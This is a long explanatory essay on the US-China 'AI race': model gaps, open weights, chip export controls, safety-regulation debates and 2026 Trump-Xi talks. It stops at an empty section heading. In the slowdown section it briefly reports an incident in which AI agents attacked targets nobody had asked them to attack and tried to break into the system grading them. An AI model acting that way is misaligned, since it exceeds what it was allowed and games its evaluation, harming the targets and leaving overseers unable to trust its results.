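# The "AI race" between the United States and China, and whether a rival's success is a loss

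## The companies, the governments and the gap between their models

The phrase "AI race" describes the development of artificial intelligence as a contest between countries that one of them can win. The countries are nearly always the United States and China, because they build most of the models that matter. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of 59 significant models from American developers in 2025, 35 from Chinese developers, and one each from France and Britain. In American politics, the phrase often also implies that whatever China gains in AI, the United States loses. Checking that claim requires knowing who makes the models, what the makers do with them, and how far apart the two countries' models are.

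### The developers

Three American companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. All three sell access to their models. Individuals subscribe to an app, while businesses send requests over the internet to machines run by the developer or a licensed cloud company, and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. People call these closed models because they never leave those machines.

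OpenAI and Google also give away some models, though not their best. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability index, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 among the free models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The free model scored about 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, is now the strongest American model that anyone can download.

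Four Chinese companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its model R1. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. Z.ai, until recently called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the company in unusual detail in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and its market value had reached $65 billion by mid-July. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate above $65 billion in August.

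These companies sell access too, but they also publish most of their leading models for anyone to download. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale as a service on July 16, 2026 and promised the downloadable version by July 27. Alibaba is more selective. Epoch's list shows Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, described Chinese labs as moving toward keeping their best models to themselves. That description fits Alibaba but fits Moonshot less well, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model of the year, in November.

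### What publishing the weights does

A model's weights are the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. To run the model, a computer loads these numbers and does arithmetic with them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the benefits and risks of releasing a model's weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their own work. They pay only for computing, and nobody can change or withdraw the model they are using. But the developer loses every safeguard that depends on running the model for users. It can no longer watch for misuse, ban a customer, filter out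 dangerous requests or fix a weakness after release. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still works to a point, but a user with the weights can often undo that training easily. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai conceded it cannot control how people modify or use its GLM-5.3 model once the weights are public.

"Using a Chinese model" covers quite different arrangements. A person who types into Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own website sends the text to the developer's servers, and the developer can store it, filter the answers, or swap in a new version overnight. A bank that downloads the weights and runs them in its own data centre sends nothing to China. Many customers do something in between and rent the model from a third company that hosts it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, an American host of open models,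 handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's business interface handled at the end of March.

The difference between downloaded weights and an online service matters for evidence as well as for privacy. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, and warned that Z.ai's online service might behave differently, especially on security and safeguards. Findings about one may therefore not hold for the other.

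Open models are free to download, but running a large one costs money. CAISI needed Nvidia's data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, which is far beyond what a home computer has. The open models are still relatively cheap to use. At the developers' list prices, AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

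### Chips and export controls

Developers need advanced chips both to train a model and to run it for customers. A lab with more chips can train a bigger model, try out more ideas before committing to one, and serve more users. The American advantage is largest in chips. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American designer Nvidia. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has a stake in how such figures are read, but it also reports that executives at leading Chinese labs name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint.

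American export controls limit the sale abroad of both the best AI chips and the machines for making them, and their details keep changing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, include a cap on shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers, and a bar on military users. The department tightened the controls later in the year. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. Chinese firms could still rent time in foreign data centres on Nvidia chips they could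 not buy, as TechSpot describes in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). A rule of November 16 is meant to close this gap. Chip sellers and data centres must now check who owns and controls their customers, and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, as CyberScoop reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licences, so no model existing in December 2026 reflects the rule.

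### How large the gap is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general measure, dated December 3, 2026. It uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparing models over time, and measures how long ago a closed model had the same score as today's best open one. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. By this measure, the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best American closed model and about three months ahead of the best American open model.

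The standard estimate for hacking skills, published by AISI in July 2026, is that leading open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The seven-month figure comes from longer exercises, in which a model must work its way through a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the long exercises less weight because it has few of them, and it thinks its set-up slightly underrates the open models.

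Other estimates from 2026 vary more widely. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. At the end of May, Epoch AI put the year's leading open models four months behind on average. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a well-known public exam in graduate-level science, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, the scores were 42% and 80%. Old public tests make the gap look smaller, partly because every good model scores near the top and partly because the questions may have been in the training data. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8,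 but on the unpublished test CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that each benchmark suits models of one era, and that no fixed set can compare models across several eras.

In July, Kimi K3 beat the top American models in a test of web-page coding, and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, in a joint British and American test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the same model fell well short of the leading American ones at cyberattacks. Both results can be right because the tests measured different skills.

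Some of the remaining difference between estimates comes from how the gap is calculated. Models improve in jumps from one release to the next, so an open model's score usually falls between those of two closed ones. The pseudonymous scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can date the gap from the closed model just above, from the one just below, or from a smooth line through all the closed models. Raschka dates it from the first closed model to equal or pass the open one, which tends to make the lag look short. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

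*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that a research arm of Bloomberg put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These percentages are differences in test scores, and they don't translate into time in any fixed way. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 8% below the leader and was three months behind, while Ergo scored 12% below and was six months behind.

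The gap between released models is probably a few months, and longer on hard new tasks. The published figures exclude models that labs have finished but not released, and the gap between those could be larger or smaller.

### A lab, a state or a country

When people say that China might win, they can mean that a Chinese company builds the best model in the world, that the Chinese state controls such a model, or that China's economy and armed forces get the most out of AI, whoever built it. Any one of these can happen without the others.

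If Moonshot published the weights of a model better than any Claude, a Chinese lab would lead the world, but the Chinese state would have the same weights as everyone else, apart from any access it had before publication. An American manufacturer could run the model on American servers and keep the profit. The state's influence over the lab is a separate question. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. The jurisdiction is undisputed, but control can mean anything from buying a company's products to directing its research, and a firm like Z.ai, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, also answers to private investors.

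A country also does not need the best model to gain from AI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles, though DeepSeek has consistently been months behind the frontier. Anthropic ranks model quality as the most important part of the competition but grants that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services.

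The distinction between companies and government also applies to the United States. American companies build the best models according to the general indexes. The government does not own them, but it can restrain them. In June 2026 it restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic responded by suspending access worldwide. According to digit.fyi, the suspension covered Fable 5 and the Mythos models; the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* mentions only Fable 5. During the weeks of the suspension, an American company had the best model, but many American businesses could not use it. By December a later Fable model was publicly available and at the top of Raschka's ranking.

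An American lab's success can also benefit China. Foreign customers buy American models, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of Claude and other American models to copy their abilities. If the accusation is right, American labs' research spending helps improve models that Chinese companies give away, including to Americans.

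## How AI competition came to be treated as a national-security race

American politicians treat a rival's better AI as a threat to their country's survival, although countries compete over cars and solar panels without seeing them that way. Scholars of international relations call this shift securitisation, the process by which people persuade an audience that a threat is grave enough to justify exceptional measures. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) takes the idea from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who treat "security" as a status that a subject gains through argument. The theory does not settle whether the threat is real, since a government can securitise a real danger or an invented one. Either way, the government gains money and powers that voters might otherwise have refused it.

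### How the framing took hold

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles noticed at once. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 investigation, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon put the contest on a par with the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Technology executives used the contest to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on tools such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In his notes for the hearing, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he had also prepared the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

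Under President Biden, the framing became policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the controls to a small circle of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

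After ChatGPT's release, a more specific fear spread among these officials, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was close and would arrive suddenly. They thought whoever got it first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Two essays from 2024 are the best-known statements of this fear. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise AGI's importance, and he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply to stay ahead of it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. The rivals could then accept democratic reform in return for a share of the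 benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance.

Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, attended Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The next day he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." By July the administration had an AI Action Plan, and its first line describes the United States as in a race "to achieve global dominance in AI".

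Trump's advisers still described AI competition with China as a race, but they changed what counted as winning. Several of them don't believe that AGI is near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it is imminent a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. The same race framing thus accompanied the 2022 ban on selling advanced chips to China, the looser licensing of January 2026 and the tighter rule of that November, so it is little help in choosing between these policies.

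### What the official documents mean by safety

China's leaders also speak of AI as a security matter, but the word may not mean the same thing in Beijing as in Washington. Guo and Zhang tested this on official texts from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They slid a window 15 words wide along the texts and counted which terms fell inside it together. For each pair of terms x and y they then computed a score,

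ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y),

where p is the share of windows that contain a term or a pair. The score is 0 if two terms meet only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

In the European texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), and in the Chinese texts the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was associated with "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms best connected to other well-connected terms. These concerned certification procedures in the European texts, sectors such as education, employment and finance in the American texts, and generated content and its labelling in the Chinese texts. They conclude that Europeans govern AI as a product to certify, Americans as a system to make reliable,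 and the Chinese as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

The American result is based on very little text. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 windows in the whole American collection. If the window moves one word at a time, as the counts suggest, each use of a word is counted in 15 windows, so the strongest American association probably comes from one sentence. The Chinese figure is based on about nine mentions of stability, and the European one on about 65 of health. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts may differ from what officials enforce.

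The United States and China can compete over a single asset even if they regulate different things, though some argue otherwise. US export controls and China's complaints about them concern the same chips, however each side's regulations define safety. If their regulations do differ in this way, the difference matters more for diplomacy, because two delegations could agree on "AI safety" and go home to enforce different things.

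### Who benefits from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argue in a forthcoming paper that technology companies have spread the story of an AI race to win contracts, investment and lighter regulation. Transformer's account draws on this paper, and the three co-authors include the article's writer and the publication's editor.

AI companies and their investors have cited competition with China when seeking public money or looser regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Stanford's count of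 private investment in 2024, which Abiri cites, was far higher for the United States ($109 billion) than for China ($9.3 billion), though it leaves out government money. In its proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating it as a reason to build data centres, expand government use of AI, and relax copyright limits on training data. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

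The story of an AI race between the United States and China is convenient for those who tell it, though it could still be true. No single lobby's interest explains the story, because companies use it to argue for incompatible policies. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic says America wins by withholding chips from China.

Funding sources don't settle the matter either, because the same foundation has funded both the case for the race and the case against it. Transformer points out that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two think tanks that shaped Biden's approach. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

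Transformer concedes that some promoters of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Their concerns have some basis, since the Chinese military buys AI systems and the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead in AI. Whether they are right depends on what China has done since then.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China clearly wants to lead in AI, and prominent Chinese figures, like American officials, have described AI development as a contest. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and calling AI a strategic technology at a Politburo meeting in April 2025. In February 2025, the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in People's Daily, the party newspaper, as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

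The fear behind the chip controls is narrower: that China is rushing to build AGI in order to dominate. Transformer assembles most of the evidence against this. The AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The initiative is meant to spread AI through industry, mainly to boost the economy and cope with an ageing and shrinking population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI only to promise that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

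Official statements are weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, since a government that wanted AGI first might well keep quiet about it. Abiri notes that Beijing's deliberations are opaque and that scholars have to infer its aims from public statements. The state's use of its computing power is better evidence. A serious state-led attempt at AGI would require centralising that power, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so.

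Chinese companies have more ambitious goals for AI than those in the state's documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, now Z.ai, have all said that they want to build AGI. Their meaning is slightly less clear in translation, because the Chinese term reads more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and doesn't suggest a final turning point in history as strongly as "AGI" does in San Francisco. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world, which would mean that larger language models alone would not be enough.

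Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. The comparison has aged quickly, because Z.ai's market value soared after its listing in January. More importantly, a lab that cannot buy enough good chips will spend less on training whether or not it wants AGI, so low spending under export controls can't show what China would do without them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says that betting everything on scale would make no sense for labs with so few chips and so little capital.

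In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander calls China's resulting strategy "fast follow". On his account, China accepts having models a year or two behind America's, spends a decade learning to make its own chips, and meanwhile puts AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than Americans do. He reasons that a government that believed in superintelligence would not be so calm about coming second. That inference is fair, but he says his account comes mostly from personal conversations.

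Up to the spring of 2026, China was competing hard to lead in AI, and some of its companies were aiming at AGI, but there is no good evidence of a state crash programme. Nearly all the evidence behind this assessment predates the summer of 2026, when, according to Amodei, AI began to speed up the development of its own successors. Beijing may have drawn new conclusions since.

### Would safety rules hand China the lead?

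In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its supporters defended as necessary to win the race, but it never became law. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". For it to work, rules would have to slow developers enough to matter, the speed gained by dropping them would have to produce a lasting lead, and reaching the frontier first would have to make the country safer, even after counting the dangers of getting there carelessly.

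On whether a lead would last, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best American model's advantage on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Public tests of this kind tend to understate the gap, but the 2026 estimates, which measure it in months, also show a short lead. Abiri concludes that governments are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. A supporter of Cruz could use the same numbers to argue that a country only months ahead can't risk losing any of its lead. They disagree about how much a lead of a few months is worth, which measuring the gap can't settle.

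Alexander has estimated how much safety rules would slow American AI companies. He took the main American safety bills of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report bad results. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a model like GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the increase nearer 1%, and he added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. With these added costs, an American lab that could otherwise train a model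 ten times the size of China's best could train one about 9.8 times the size.

Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2% loss of computing power means a delay of three to six days. He also considers the case in which he has underestimated the cost of a rule by a factor of ten and ten such rules are adopted. That would roughly double the cost of training and, at the same rate, cause a delay of four to seven months, about the whole gap that testers measured in 2026. His conclusion holds by a wide margin for the rules whose costs he estimated, but it doesn't hold for every possible rule.

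His estimate that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years now looks too high. The best Chinese models of 2026 trailed by only three to eight months. Either computing power gives less of a lead than he thought, or Chinese labs make up the difference by copying. A smaller lead makes any delay matter more, though a few days is still small next to three months.

Alexander argues more sharply that Sacks and others were inconsistent, because they opposed safety rules for fear of China but also wanted to loosen the controls on chip sales to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if chip smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued. Direct sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China would cut the ratio to about two. Alexander grants that some regulation could hurt,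 such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which requires yearly assessments from every school, hospital or business that uses AI for decisions. Rules like that slow down the use of AI, which is where China hopes to win.

Chinese developers are regulated. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, a decision Abiri reads as a milder version of the same sacrifice. But Beijing kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

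Abiri lists dangers that a lead in AI does not remove: AI-generated propaganda and cyberattacks soon, help with biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. An American model with weak safeguards can do this damage in America. The argument for haste therefore holds only if a Chinese lead would be even worse, and the burden of safety rules is not evidence either way.

### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

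In September 2026 the debate shifted from rules to the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. His second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them.

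Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law got in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still opposed a halt, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

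Amodei continued to describe AI as a race while asking for limits on his own product, which counts against the view that the race story is only a sales pitch. This doesn't prove that his motives were pure, since a slowdown that bound everyone would leave Anthropic near the front. Amodei mentions that critics have accused the company of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Altman also slowed OpenAI's development that month and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

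Amodei himself warned that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But the American lead is only about three months, so it would disappear well within the year if American companies slowed down by a year and Chinese companies carried on as before. The lead could survive if Chinese labs also slowed down, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy, or if chip controls held them back. Amodei's plan relies on the chip controls, which is why he combines a slowdown at home with denying chips to China.

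The same pairing looks less attractive from Beijing, because China would have to help make AI safe while accepting a permanent shortage of the chips it needs to catch up. China already complains that American controls constrain its companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Trump rejected the premise, telling reporters in Ireland that September, "Whoever wins with AI wins". As Xi arrived in Washington on September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean free of new guardrails. Xi said at the White House that AI must stay "always under human control".

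### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments still held their first dialogue on AI that September, as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of the Washington summit, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

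Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks for the American side, explained their aims in New York on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, says he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. This was a shift from earlier in the year, when Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A week after his New York remarks, in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Elias Mercer pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. If Guo and Zhang are right about the two countries' documents, Chinese testers may also be checking for threats to social stability and American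 ones for unreliable software, which would make their tests harder to compare.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. Ng (2026) describes hand-holding and a hug in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On AI, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

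The one new result was a reported agreement between the presidents to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it to the broadcaster CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the rule covered "any military decisions", and a little later that it covered the launch of a "major military operation". Those are very different promises, since an autonomous drone that picks its own target might break the first but not the second. In the same interview he said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

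Neither meeting produced limits on what companies may build or how fast. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very hard because both have declared AI valuable for global competition. The race framing makes cooperation harder but does not rule it out, since two governments that describe each other as rivals in AI still agreed to warn each other of accidents.

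### Does the framing create the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it could make it real. A government that thinks its rival is racing has a reason to race too. Some evidence comes from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which took place just as Washington released the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Alexander, who accepts the race for the sake of argument, thinks American caution could have the opposite effect and give Chinese safety advocates more room.

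Chip controls are a second possible mechanism. Washington restricts China's access to chips because it fears Chinese AI, and China responds by building its own chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few even of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, as they tried to develop their own industry. But the controls may have sped up an effort China had already chosen to make. Xi was telling the Politburo to master core AI technologies in 2018, four years before the controls, and Alexander argues that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did.

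American talk of a race to AGI does not seem to have been enough to start one in China. As of spring 2026, after more than three years of chip controls, the Chinese government had not gathered the country's computing power for an attempt at AGI. The effect of such talk is easier to see in the United States. In September, American executives who had just warned of catastrophe told the public that competition from China was a key reason they felt pressure to keep building, although their closest competitors were one another.

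## What would count as winning, and whether a lead can be decisive

American politicians who want to win the AI race with China disagree about what winning would be, so a policy can succeed under one definition but fail under another. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Yet in September 2025, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had said that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025).

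### Four meanings of winning

The most dramatic meaning of winning is building AGI before China does. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get there first. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden and now a professor at Stanford, says in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) that people who think this way mostly watch which country has the most capable models and which has the most high-end computing power. Both are proxies, because nobody agrees on what AGI is. For the same reason, a country could announce that it had won and its rival could reasonably deny it.

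David Sacks's goal is a world that runs on American technology. He told a conference in June 2025 that if American technology makes up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. If Huawei's chips are everywhere in five years, he said in remarks quoted by The Vibes, "that means we lost". Krishnan's measure is market share across chips, models and applications together, which he admitted is hard to calculate.

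Sacks's measure counts American technology wherever it is used, so an Nvidia chip in a Shanghai data centre counts as a point for the United States. In the same speech, he also wanted a large gap in computing power between the two countries and no advanced chips for America's adversaries. Selling advanced chips to China would help the United States by his measure but undermine both of those aims.

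Others think the winner will be the country that puts AI to use fastest. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* names several of them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at the legal site Lawfare, want the United States to copy China's emphasis on practical applications. Mike Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), asks whether America is "racing toward the wrong finish line" while China builds AI into its industry. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made a longer historical argument for the same view. By this definition, a country could own all the world's best models and still lose if its factories and hospitals used them poorly.

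The last meaning of winning is military superiority, which has its own timetable. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania expects the competition for markets to be a marathon but thinks the military competition could peak sooner. Many American commanders believe that Xi Jinping wants the capacity to invade Taiwan by 2027. If they are right, an advantage that lasts only through 2027 could matter a great deal militarily even if it has little commercial value.

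Anthropic combines most of these meanings in its paper on competition with China, which describes four fronts:

- intelligence, or which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or which countries work AI most effectively into their businesses and public services;
- global distribution, or whose chips, cloud services and models the world economy runs on;
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

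Military power is not on the list because Anthropic treats it mainly as a product of the first two items. Resilience is the unusual entry, and Anthropic does not develop the idea. Including it would mean that a country could lead in models, use them everywhere, and still lose ground because mass unemployment or unrest had paralysed its government.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line. It expects the two sides to keep competing for advantage, with no final victory for either. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and conclude that the contest is not a race and is not worth pursuing, whereas Anthropic thinks it is both worthwhile and urgent.

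Kahl and Jim Mitre make a similar list of five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, separating the use of AI by armies and spies from its use in the economy. Their fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl says both countries should avoid. Of the contests on these lists, only a race to AGI even looks as if it could end. Market share and adoption can rise and then fall. Even if Sacks's 80% were reached in 2030, the result could be different in 2035.

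### A hard case: selling the H200 to China

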